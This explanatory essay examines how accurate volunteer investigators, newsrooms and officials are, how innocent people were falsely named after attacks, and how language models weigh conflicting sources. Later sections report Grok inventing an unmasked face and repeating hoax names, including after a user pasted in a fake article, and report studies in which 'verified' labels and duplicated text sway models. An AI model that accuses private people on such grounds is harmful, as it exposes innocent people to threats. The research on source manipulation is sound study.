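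The study measured topics and roles and doesn't report how many identifications were right. It reports that numerous arrests and legal proceedings used the volunteers' findings, and cites court papers from two federal prosecutions. A citation in a charging document means that investigators found a lead useful enough to follow, and usually that they then gathered their own evidence. It is good evidence about that one identification, but not about the tips the FBI discarded. The more than 840 arrests by June 2022 are a total for the whole federal investigation, so they don't measure the group's accuracy either.

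Yu and colleagues also found no mechanism for enforcing the rule against posting names. They warn that a community gathered around a few influential accounts is a good target for disinformation, because one planted error could reach everyone.

### The missing denominator

The rule against publishing names protects innocent people, but it also hides volunteers' mistakes. If a volunteer sends the FBI a wrong name and an agent rules the person out, the public does not learn of it. Correct identifications become public when a court unseals the charges. Observers can therefore count the correct identifications but not the total, so they cannot calculate how often volunteers are right.

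Most open-source investigation has this problem, including Bellingcat's. The claims discussed above make a short list:

| Bellingcat's claim | What later checked it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The MH17 launcher came from the 53rd Brigade | Official investigators reached the same conclusion | Confirmed |
| Russia altered its satellite pictures | Other researchers, using other software | Supported, though the original method was weak |
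| A colonel general was linked to MH17 | No court ruling | Open |
| A military intelligence officer was involved in MH17 | No court ruling | Open |
| Video contradicts the official account of Renee Good's death | Several newsrooms, using much of the same footage | Supported, with investigations unfinished |
| Alex Pretti held a phone, not a gun, as he faced agents | Several newsrooms, using much of the same footage | Supported |
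| Two agents fired at Alex Pretti | Internal government review | Confirmed |

None of the seven claims has proved false. If only the two officially confirmed claims are counted as correct, accuracy is between 29% and 100%. Counting the supported claims as well raises the lower limit to 71%. But these limits apply only to the seven claims, which are on the list because they became famous. A fair estimate of Bellingcat's accuracy would require a random sample of the many hundreds of investigations it has published.

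Survivorship bias can make a track record look much better than it is, because successes stay visible while failures drop out of sight. Suppose an investigator is right 60% of the time, and journalists write about half of the correct findings, because a court or an inquiry later confirms them, but only about one in twenty of the wrong ones. Then 94% of the findings that a reader or a search engine comes across will be correct. Whole groups can disappear in the same way, when volunteers delete their accounts after embarrassing mistakes and readers judge the method by those who remain.

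Investigations that a group abandons for lack of proof shouldn't count in its accuracy rate, since the reader only needs to know how often its published claims are right. If a group publishes one finding in ten and nearly all of the published ones are right, what it publishes deserves a high weight.

### Volunteers whose error rates are known

We can calculate an accuracy rate for some volunteer projects because somebody checked all of their claims or a sample of them. The best measurements come from wildlife photographs. *A Generalized Approach for Producing, Quantifying, and Validating Citizen Science Data from Wildlife Images* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) examines a website where more than 28,000 volunteers named the animals in 1.51 million pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. About 27 people looked at each picture, and their most common answer counted as the group's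 answer. The group was right on 98% of the 3,829 pictures that experts had also identified.

Volunteers made more errors of both kinds with rare species, which the average doesn't show. The arithmetic is the same as for faces. If a species appears in one picture in a thousand, and volunteers wrongly report it in one in a thousand of the others, about half of its reported sightings are false. So a source that is 98% accurate overall may be unreliable on surprising claims, which are the ones people most want to check.

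On the social network X, volunteers under pseudonyms write Community Notes, short corrections that appear below misleading posts. The system doesn't simply count votes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's earlier name, describe a model that predicts each rating of a note as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

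The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. In the original version, a score above 0.40 made the note visible to everyone.

*Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Allen, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined a random sample of 205 of the 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccines that users saw in the first year after the programme went global. About 97% were entirely accurate. That is impressive for anonymous volunteers, but the study covers one subject with plenty of good published research, and only notes that had already passed the filter for being shown to users. It also predates X's 2025 decision to let AI programs write notes.

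The filter makes the published notes more accurate, but it also holds back accurate ones. In *Rated Not Helpful*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections. For 209 of them, volunteers had written an accurate note that X didn't show to all users. The volunteers also depend on institutions for much of their evidence. About half the vaccine notes cited highly credible sources such as medical journals. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cite professional fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier work had reported.

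Complaints about scientific papers are harder to check, because the journals that could settle them often fail to act. On the website PubPeer, critics point out suspicious images and statistics in published papers, usually under pseudonyms. *How Do Journals Deal with Problematic Articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) classified the comments on 17,244 papers. Of the papers whose comments described a problem serious enough to deserve a notice from the journal, only 21.5% had received one. The critics' true accuracy could be anywhere above that figure, because the journals had rejected some complaints and never answered others.

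The range was much narrower at a journal that investigated every complaint. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) screened 960 papers from *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and flagged 59 for duplicated images. The journal's investigations led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions. It took no action on the other 13, mostly because the paper was too old or the laboratory had closed. At least 46 of the 59 flags (78%) were therefore right. These critics used their real names and worked with the journal, so the result shows how accurate careful image-checking can be but doesn't measure the accuracy of typical PubPeer comments.

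### Institutions under the same test

Institutions rarely publish a denominator for their own claims either. A large but old study of newspapers, *Accuracy Matters* (Maier, 2005), sent stories from 14 American papers to the people cited in them as sources and asked about mistakes. These sources reported at least one mistake in 61% of the stories. That figure includes complaints about emphasis and omission as well as wrong facts, and the sources may be biased judges. Most of the errors were minor, which is a reason to record how serious mistakes are as well as how many there are.

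The evidence on statements by police and security agencies about their own use of force consists of individual cases. A week after Good's death, an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the leg. Federal authorities claimed that he and a second man had attacked an officer with a shovel and a broomstick. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because video suggested that officers had lied, and by September 2026 they had charged the officer who fired with making false statements, according to Durkin Richer (2026), in *AP Source*. The charge alone does not prove that he lied. Authorities took weeks to withdraw their story. The most damaging detail for the institution is that they had access to the footage within hours, according to a Times report cited in Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026).

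Time looked at a larger group of shootings by immigration officers and found that in almost every case federal authorities justified the shooting by saying the car was a weapon or the agent's life was in danger, even when evidence contradicted them. Like the port authority's statement about the pump, such a stock account is hardly evidence. The cases justify giving little weight to Homeland Security's first statements about why an agent fired. They don't yield an error rate for the department, because they too are a selected sample. Reporters investigate the shootings that look wrong, and a case where video supports the official version attracts less attention.

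They don't justify distrusting everything the department publishes. The internal review of the Pretti shooting came from an office in the same department that made the original claim about the handgun. An institution's record therefore has to be broken down by office as well as by kind of claim.

### Practices that go with accuracy

Independent judgments have the best measured support. In the Serengeti project, where volunteers answered without seeing one another's choices, five volunteers per picture were enough to get 90% of the pictures right, and about 27 were enough for 98%. Thousands of retweets of one Sedition Hunters poster don't add comparable support. A second reviewer inside a group should help in a similar way if they look at the raw material before hearing the conclusion, though none of the cases above measures that effect separately.

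Showing the evidence makes errors easier to find. HotAir's complaint about the Times, the criticism of Bellingcat's satellite work and the Dutch court's examination of the launcher pictures were possible because other people could look at the same images. Checking where an image was taken is easier still if the investigator gives the coordinates and marks the chimney, road bend and row of trees that match, because a stranger can then repeat the comparison in minutes. Bellingcat's *Five Shots in Five Minutes*, on an agent's use of a less-lethal launcher in Minneapolis, maps each shot from video and attributes the judgment that some were "punitive" to outside experts, so a reader can accept the map and still question the judgment.

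A person can publish every photograph and still draw the wrong conclusion. Publishing a comparison of faces may even make matters worse, because viewers who find the resemblance persuasive spread the accusation. If volunteers report a name privately to the police, someone with access to phone records, travel data or an alibi can rule out an innocent person before the public sees the name. Private reporting reduces the harm from wrong identifications but does not necessarily make them rarer. Police could publish the share of volunteers' tips that proved right without revealing names, which would supply the denominator missing from the Sedition Hunters' record.

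## How innocent people came to be named

In most of the cases below, an innocent person's name reached the public before police could rule the person out, and in two of them journalists helped spread it.

### Boston, 2013

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, and three days later the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Reddit users thought one suspect looked like a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. The picture was grainy, and they had no other evidence. O'Brien (2025) recalls in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* how commenters on Reddit and other forums spread the accusation.

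That night a Twitter user claimed that police had read out the student's name over the radio. Reporters from established outlets repeated the claim to their followers, though nobody has found the name in recordings of the police channel. To readers, the police now seemed to be a second source for the name. By morning police had identified the real suspects, two brothers. The student's family had received abuse while still searching for him. He turned out to have died, apparently by suicide.

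News organisations also made mistakes that week. On 17 April CNN and the Associated Press reported an arrest that had not happened. The next day the New York Post filled its front page with a photograph of two spectators carrying bags, who had nothing to do with the bombing, and told readers that investigators were looking for them.

### Brown University: a detained man and an accused student

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine others at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He had covered his face with a medical mask, and police took five days to find him.

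The first false reports came from officials. President Trump posted that the suspect was in custody and reversed himself about 20 minutes later (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025, *Trump's posts on Brown shooting, Reiner killing highlight a rush to post*). According to Defector, a tip overnight led police to a "person of interest", and the FBI used phone data to track him to a hotel room. The authorities released him late on Sunday after deciding he had nothing to do with the shooting.

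By then several newsrooms had published his name, citing unnamed sources. In *Sign of the times*, the media critic Dan Kennedy (2025) lists the Washington Post, NBC News and CNN among them and adds that some outlets seem to have deleted their stories afterwards. All three may have relied on the same few officials. McCarthy (2025) reports in *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe* that social media users then posted photographs of a different man with the same name.

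On Monday 15 December a pseudonymous X account posted the name and photograph of a current student beside a police picture of the gunman. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) found that the account's posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. The police pictures didn't show the gunman's face clearly, so other users compared his walk with video of the student at a pro-Palestinian protest. According to Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025), they also treated the student's Palestinian identity and political activity as suspicious. Only weeks before, The Blaze, a conservative website, had retracted a story that used amateur "gait analysis" to accuse a former law enforcement officer of planting the pipe bombs found in Washington on 6 January 2021.

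Two further facts then seemed to support the accusation, and both probably resulted from it. University web pages that mentioned the student disappeared, and accounts with millions of followers presented this as a cover-up. A senior Justice Department official also drew attention to the missing pages. Brown said it sometimes removes pages to protect a person under attack. A commentator then claimed, citing a source, that police were looking into the student. The student's lawyers at Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, confirm that investigators asked where he had been that day, but a member of a local agency on the case told AFP, McCarthy's news service, that he was never a person of interest. Police have to follow up tips, and thousands of strangers had seen his name by Tuesday. An innocent man accused in public is about as likely as a guilty one to have pages about him removed and to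 be questioned by police, so neither fact should have changed anyone's estimate of his guilt much.

Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, corrected the claim on Tuesday, saying that if the name meant anything to the investigation, police would be looking for that person. The posts continued until the authorities named the gunman on Thursday night, and the student received a stream of death threats. Whoever ran the account that started the posts later told him that they had only said he "fit the description".

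### Brown University: the grey Nissan

The useful report came from a man whom police call John. *‘He blew this case right open’* (Kruesi, 2025) and Gizmodo's *How a Reddit Post Helped Find the Brown University Shooting Suspect* reconstruct his account from a police affidavit. About two hours before the shooting, John met the gunman in a bathroom of the engineering building and noticed that the man's clothes were too light for the weather. Outside, he saw the man unlock a car with a key fob, walk up to it, then suddenly turn back. John looked at the car and its plates. The two kept crossing paths around the block until John, from about two feet away, asked the man why he was circling when his car was back there.

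After the authorities released pictures of the gunman, John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental", and described exactly where it had been parked. Sottile points out in *The Providence mayor wants the Reddit tipster to get a $50,000 FBI* that this was one of countless comments on the case. An anonymous tipster sent John's comment to the police.

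None of the video police had released by then showed such a car. According to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), investigators went back through their recordings and found a grey-blue Nissan sedan. They also had footage of the gunman meeting an unknown man near the same spot. On Wednesday they published pictures of this man, and that evening John walked up to two patrol officers on the street and said he was both the man in the pictures and the Reddit poster.

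Licence-plate cameras were no use until detectives had a description to search for. They then narrowed thousands of possible vehicles to two, according to an outside review covered in Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026). A rental company in Boston supplied the driver's name, Claudio Neves Valente. Officers found him dead in a New Hampshire storage unit on Thursday, and his DNA matched traces on ballistic evidence from the classroom building.

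Accounts differ on the day of the post, but Monday 15 December has much better support than Tuesday 16 December. The police report dates only the tip about the post, which arrived on Tuesday. O'Brien writes that the Associated Press contacted John on Tuesday, a day after he posted. Shea (2026), in *Brown external review identifies security, leadership gaps in mass shooting response*, also gives 15 December, as does Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*, although that article puts the tip on Wednesday, a day later than the police do. The Star's *A Reddit post led to a breakthrough in the Brown shooting investigation* (2025) says John approached the authorities a day after he posted. He approached them on Wednesday, which would put the post on Tuesday, but the Star probably confused the post with the tip.

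### Why the Reddit post held up

John reported something he had seen, whereas the people who accused the student had only seen pictures. In a search of a whole city or country, somebody will always look similar, as the false-match calculation for the arsonist's face showed.

Resemblance can still be good evidence once something else has pointed to a suspect. Providence police also relied on it, noting a distinctive walk in clips of the gunman from before and after the shooting. After the car had led them to Neves Valente, they found rental-company video from November in which he wore what they judged to be the same outfit. The X users had instead picked their suspect because of the resemblance.

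The car was also a checkable detail that a hoaxer could not have copied from the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real witness has a 90% chance of describing a car that later turns up in unreleased video, and a hoaxer has a 1% chance. Finding the Nissan then multiplies the odds that the poster was a real witness by 90. Someone who had given the comment a 5% chance of being genuine should now give it about 83%.

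The forum probably helped as well. Other users urged John to tell the FBI, as the Sedition Hunters asked their readers to do, and he said he did. O'Brien reports that harmful accusations were largely absent there and gives part of the credit to the volunteer moderators. The chief moderator had been on Reddit for about 15 years and remembered the false accusation of 2013. This comes from one forum in one week, in a city with its own reasons to be careful, so it is weak evidence about Reddit in general. John's post was also less dangerous because it named no one. If he had been wrong about the Nissan, detectives would have wasted some time on a car.

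Kennedy objects that John should have gone to the police before posting, because his comment might have warned the gunman. That is fair, but Gizmodo points out that nobody knows whether John would have gone to the police at all without the forum's encouragement. Shea adds that John was homeless and that campus security knew he had often trespassed in the engineering building. Anyone who judged witnesses by social standing would have ranked him far below the investors and officials who were spreading the accusation against the student.

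### An invented face in Minneapolis

The immigration agent who shot Renee Good on 7 January 2026 wore a mask in every bystander video. X users uploaded frames and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. Grok generated a face, and the picture spread that night with a name attached. NPR could not establish where the name came from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026).

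By Thursday morning at least two men with that name were receiving abuse. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other, who owned a gun shop in Missouri, told Tuquero (*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, 2026) that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

An image generator cannot recover the part of a face hidden by a mask. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, told NPR that such tools tend to hallucinate facial details, so a picture can look clear but be useless for identifying anyone. Below the eyes, Grok would have drawn much the same face whoever wore the mask. A real man's resemblance to that face is therefore about equally likely whether or not he wore the mask. The gun-shop owner did look like the picture, Tuquero notes, which may be why someone picked him, or may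 be chance.

Tuquero corrected the claim by tracing the pictures to a frame of a published video in which the agent's face was covered. By then, newspapers had reported the agent's real name. Officials had said that a car dragged the same agent in June, and the details they gave matched a federal court filing that named him. Because the incident was unusual, this match ruled out far more people than a facial resemblance would.

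### What Grok repeated

In Minneapolis, people put a name to a picture that Grok had supplied. In two earlier cases, Grok repeated a false name that others had posted online.

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. While he was still at large, an account posing as a Fox television station in Reno named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the gunman and published his photograph. According to This Is Tucson, the banker looked like a man whom officers had led away in handcuffs on video, but that man was not the gunman either. Users asked Grok whether the claim was true, and Grok repeated it, according to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. NDTV adds that Grok described the banker as a registered Democrat in Utah and credited CNN and the New York Times with the news. The Times article that PolitiFact (2025) lists among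 its sources was headlined "Canadian Man Falsely Named as Charlie Kirk's Shooter on Social Media".

CBS News counted ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities named him. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but by then the wrong face and name were circulating on X. The banker learned of the accusation when his daughter called in a panic and told him to delete his accounts. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also wrongly named an audience member as the person of interest, according to a CBS passage quoted by The Blaze. He had asked Kirk the last question before the shot, so his name would have appeared in many articles about the killing.

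Futurism, citing the Times, traces the false name to the impostor account. No public information shows whether Grok found that account's post through a search or read the claim in the thread where users had asked about it. Grok's own attributions are not reliable evidence of its sources, since it wrongly credited CNN and the Times.

The attack on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, when two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event, is better documented. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a rifle from one of the gunmen, but a fake news site credited this to "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who did not exist. The article was on X by 9.46 that evening, less than three hours after the attack began. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) gives the later times. An analyst exposed the story as a hoax at 12.20 a.m. Five minutes later Grok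 gave the false name in a reply, and it kept doing so for about an hour. Its answers then alternated between the two names before it began calling the story AI-generated fake news, though at 4 a.m. it was still occasionally naming Crabtree.

Information Age found that Grok answered correctly when a user first asked for the hero's real name, but changed its answer after a second user gave it the text of the hoax article. The false source in that exchange came from the prompt, not from a failure of search ranking. Grok's later replies are harder to explain because they had no links. It mentioned Crabtree even to someone asking about a children's book, which suggests that the name had by then reached it in other ways.

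Some users wanted Grok to give the wrong answer. One replied to a viral post about al-Ahmed that the hero was really Crabtree, then asked Grok "who's edward crabtree?" and got an answer they could show as confirmation. A question that contains a false name will mostly retrieve pages that contain the same name. Another version of the hoax, in a post with more than 80,000 views, kept al-Ahmed's age and fruit shop and changed little except the name. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the story to the fake site.

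The Bondi attack also led to a false accusation against a man who had the same first and last name as one of the gunmen. Users took a 2019 Facebook photograph of him in a green cricket shirt and set it beside a picture of the attacker. The man posted a video saying he had no connection with the attack. He told reporters that he had received death threats and was "terrified" to leave home, according to L'Orient Today (2025).

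### Arrests after a face match

Police can make the same mistake as a crowd, and they can jail the person they misidentify. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, discovered that the vehicle he had bought was stolen. The sheriff's office had surveillance footage and a fake identity card from the sale, and facial-recognition software linked them to a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a reported 85% match. The Charlotte man spent nearly three months in jail. According to his lawyer, work records put him about 400 miles away at the time of the sale (Oladeji, 2026, *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*). Prosecutors dropped the charges about a year after the investigation began. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children.

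If the 85% is a similarity score, as such figures usually are, it measures how closely the two faces matched, rather than the chance that he was the seller, which also depends on how many faces the software searched. The sheriff's office replied that the match was one factor among several, but the strength of that defence depends on what the others were. If an officer or the buyer only agreed that the man's photograph looked right, that added little. The work records were independent evidence, and they suggested that he was not the seller.

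Detroit has turned this reasoning into a rule. Its police wrongly arrested a man in 2020 after a facial recognition match. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

### Warning signs visible at the time

A warning sign has to be something that a reader or a model could have noticed on the day and that is absent from most true reports. John's comment was pseudonymous and unconfirmed, had no photograph, and appeared on the site best known for the Boston mistake. Those features are popular candidates for warning signs, but a filter built on them would have removed the best lead in the case. The following signs would have flagged at least one of the false claims without flagging his comment.

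- The post names a private person, and nobody involved says they saw that person do anything. In Boston and at Brown, anyone could also see that the pictures were too poor, or the face too well covered, to support a match.
- The supporting facts are ones that an accusation would produce by itself, such as deleted web pages or questions from the police.
- Only the name connects the person to the event. The police had said that the younger Bondi gunman was critically injured, so the healthy man speaking in a video could not be him.
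- The source is brand new or imitates another one. The Bondi hoax site went online on the day of the attack with an address close to that of a real outlet, The Daily Aus. It had one other article, its remaining links led nowhere, and it described a former police commissioner as still in office. In the Kirk case, a look at the Reno station's own website might have exposed the impostor.
- A picture shows more than any recording did. Several versions of the "unmasked" agent circulated at once, in one of which he was smiling.
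- News reports name someone whom police have detained but not charged, and they cite only unnamed sources.
- The name comes from the user's question or pasted text, and a search that leaves it out does not find it.

A careful hoaxer could have invented the grey Nissan without showing any of these signs. On Monday night, John's comment was therefore enough to justify a call to the tip line, but not yet enough for a model to tell a reader that the gunman drove that car.

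## Testing which source a model believes when two disagree

After the Bondi Beach attack, Grok named a man who did not exist. It may have done so because of how the fake site looked, how users phrased their questions, or how often the name appeared. Nobody can separate these influences afterwards. In an experiment, researchers can keep a claim fixed and change only the source attached to it.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to see which of two disagreeing sources they believed. The questions concerned fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, so the models could not know the answers from training. For each question, the model saw two tables that differed in one value. For example, one table gave a woman's birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The test used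 7,440 such pairs, and for each one the model had to choose A or B.

The sources were fictional too. A table might come from an institution such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a newspaper in an imaginary town, a person with a common American name, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. This separates how a model treats a type of source from any preference it has among real outlets.

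The score compares the model's answer with and without sources:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a registry supports 1986 and a social media user supports 1987. If naming the sources raises the model's probability for 1986 from 0.50 to 0.62, the score is +0.12 in the registry's favour. A score of zero means that the two sources influenced the model equally. Subtracting the probability without named sources corrects for any tendency to choose one year regardless of its source. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

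### Institutions above individuals

All 13 models tested by Schuster and colleagues favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven models preferred both institutional types to both individual types. Each model was also consistent, so one that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to people always preferred governments to people. With a reworded prompt or different answer labels, between 9 and 11 models still preferred both institutional types.

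A consistent preference can still be small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government source gained 29.6 percentage points against no source but only 3.4 against a social media user, so having any source mattered far more than which source it was.

Whether the ranking is sensible depends on the question. A civil registry should be a more reliable source for a birth date than a stranger, and most of the facts in the test were of this recorded kind. The test doesn't show whether a model would give less weight to a port authority's account of what caused a fire if the authority may be liable for it. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking they found. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

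### Followers, titles and usernames

Within each type of source, popularity had a clear effect. All the models tended to favour social media users with at least 1,000 followers over users with fewer than 100, and newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one. The same numbers had no effect when labelled "Article ID" instead of "circulation", so the models were responding to popularity and not just to big numbers. Popularity is a weak reason to believe a claim, as the online bookstores in an earlier section showed, and people can buy followers.

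Most models slightly favored sources with academic titles such as "Dr." or "Prof." Some models weakly favored usernames that looked like real names, such as @Joshua_Reyes, while others weakly favored invented ones like @GrantedMortal7505. Earlier research had found that people trust usernames more when they look like real names.

This is mildly good news for pseudonymous sources, since an invented-looking name does not seem to make a model much less likely to believe a source. But the experiment changed only how the name looked. @Joshua_Reyes could be an invented name too, and neither account had a track record, which *How online misinformation works* (2025) argues should make pseudonymous testimony more reliable than anonymous testimony. A model shown only a username cannot distinguish an account with ten years of accurate posts from one opened this morning. If it also sees follower counts,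 it may give more weight to the experienced weapons analyst in the depot story, but because of the analyst's audience rather than their accuracy.

### Two accounts or two copies

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether social media users could get models to favor their claim over a government source's by agreeing with each other or repeating themselves. They compared three arrangements with the original test of one account against one government agency.

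| How the social media claim appeared | Copies of the table | Accounts named | Average change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two accounts named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| One account with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

All the models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, even when the same account posted both copies. They stayed with the government's claim when the table appeared once under two names. A second copy of the text had about five times the effect of a second name. If the models had been counting sources, two accounts would have had the same effect whether the table appeared once or twice, and a repeat from the same account would have had no effect. Most models even favored a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source.

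Some deference to a true majority would be rational. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the government agency is right 80% of the time while each account is right 70% of the time. The odds that the agency is right are 4 to 1, against 7 to 3 for one account, so a model should favour the agency over a single account. If two independent accounts agree, their odds are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, so the model should narrowly favour them over the agency. If one account posts twice, the odds stay at 7 to 3. The models therefore shifted too much in response to the repeated post. Their small response to the same table posted under two names is easier to defend, because one person may own both accounts.

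Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by training it further. Tests on other models suggest that the problem persists in a different form. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claim in each case was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, since they had no knowledge to check either kind against.

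| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, and the warning had almost no effect on them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but it believed three differently worded reports every time. Different wording is a slightly better sign of independent reporting than identical text, but anyone with a language model can reword a story in seconds.

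Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note. Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than one, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. Instead, it fell to zero, and the model rejected even the true claims. When Metales and colleagues allowed the answer "Unsure", the model chose it for every claim with the note, which is much more reasonable.

The two studies found different responses to repetition. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when one outlet printed the same report three times. In Schuster and colleagues' test, a version of the same model favoured an account that repeated itself. The model had to judge whether a single claim was true in the first test and choose between two claims in the second. A model that passes one form of repetition test may therefore fail another.

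The number of documents matters too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) measured how often documents could reverse a model's original answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in 76.5% of cases when it saw paraphrases of one document and in 67.6% when it saw distinct documents. But with only one or two documents, distinct evidence changed answers more often.

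### Asking a model whom it trusts

Asking a model which source it considers more credible is simpler than testing its behaviour, but the two results can differ. Schuster and colleagues asked the same 13 models about the same 15 contrasts between sources, for a total of 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction. For example, two models favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between tables, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

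An auditor who relied on asking models directly which source they prefer would therefore misidentify the preferred source in about one comparison in five, and would usually overestimate the strength of the preference in the rest. The models' answers were also more alike than their choices, so direct questions would understate the differences between models.

Schuster and colleagues repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered", to check whether the preferences existed only because the experiment forced a choice. When no sources are named, that option is the best answer, since the two tables are equally plausible. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources barely changed these probabilities in most models. Eleven models ranked the source types in the same order as before, so the forced choice did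 not create the ranking.

### Memory, user and document

In a real conversation, the user may also make a claim, and the model may already have its own answer. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested user claims, documents and models' own answers together. They first recorded how 27 models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics unaided. Then they added a statement from the user, a document or both, in matching language, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

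Researchers measured how much the model's own knowledge, a document and a user each multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct document by 10.5 and a correct user by 7.9. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The gap was usually modest, and on average the user had about 90% of the document's influence.

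Much of the models' preference for documents over users seems to come from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The Llama models followed users more than documents until post-training reversed this. The Qwen3 models already favoured documents, and post-training strengthened that preference. It was stronger still when they reasoned before answering.

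Preferring documents to users is a sensible default if documents are right more often. The larger problem was that most models accepted wrong answers from sources as well as right ones. When a model was wrong and a source was right, the model adopted the source's answer 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the source and the question set. When the model was right and the source was wrong, the model kept its own answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

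An older experiment found the opposite preference. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) put one paragraph in the user's question and a conflicting one in the retrieved material. In their example, the user has heard that Jobs became head of OpenAI, while the database lists Altman. Six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were more likely to follow a false paragraph from the user than a false one from the database, and up to three times more likely in extreme cases.

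The age of the models may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it. The 2025 study also found the bias towards users in Llama 3 8B. In the 2026 study, the post-trained version of that model leaned slightly towards the user on common-sense questions and towards the document on mathematics. The studies also used different texts, with whole paragraphs in the 2025 study and short statements in the 2026 one. It is too general to say that models defer to users or that they defer to documents, so a test has to use the kind of question and text that the product will handle.

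Deference to users and deference to sources also appear to be separate weaknesses. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in several open models that accompany endorsement by a user or by a source, then removed one pattern at a time. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 77.5 points and slightly raised agreement with a wrong user. Removing the user pattern affected agreement with users more than agreement with sources. Training a model to disagree with users who are wrong may therefore do little to stop it from believing an unreliable web page.

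### "Expert" and "verified" as labels

Schuster and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and measured the probability the models assigned to a letter without letting them reason. More recent experiments avoid some of these limits, first by testing newer models.

Kumar and Chopra tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on trivia questions each model could answer correctly. They then added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. A user who claimed to be an expert in the field had less effect on most models. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both, so current models can avoid the problem.

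The wording also mattered. In the open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one the most. This should worry anyone who relies on search, because publishers can label their own pages "verified". The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since the note was part of the prompt and a model could take it as the user's assurance that the source had been checked. But labels inside a page also have some effect. When Kumar and Chopra put the endorsement in a retrieved document instead, removing the source pattern still lowered agreement with wrong answers by 20 to 31 points.

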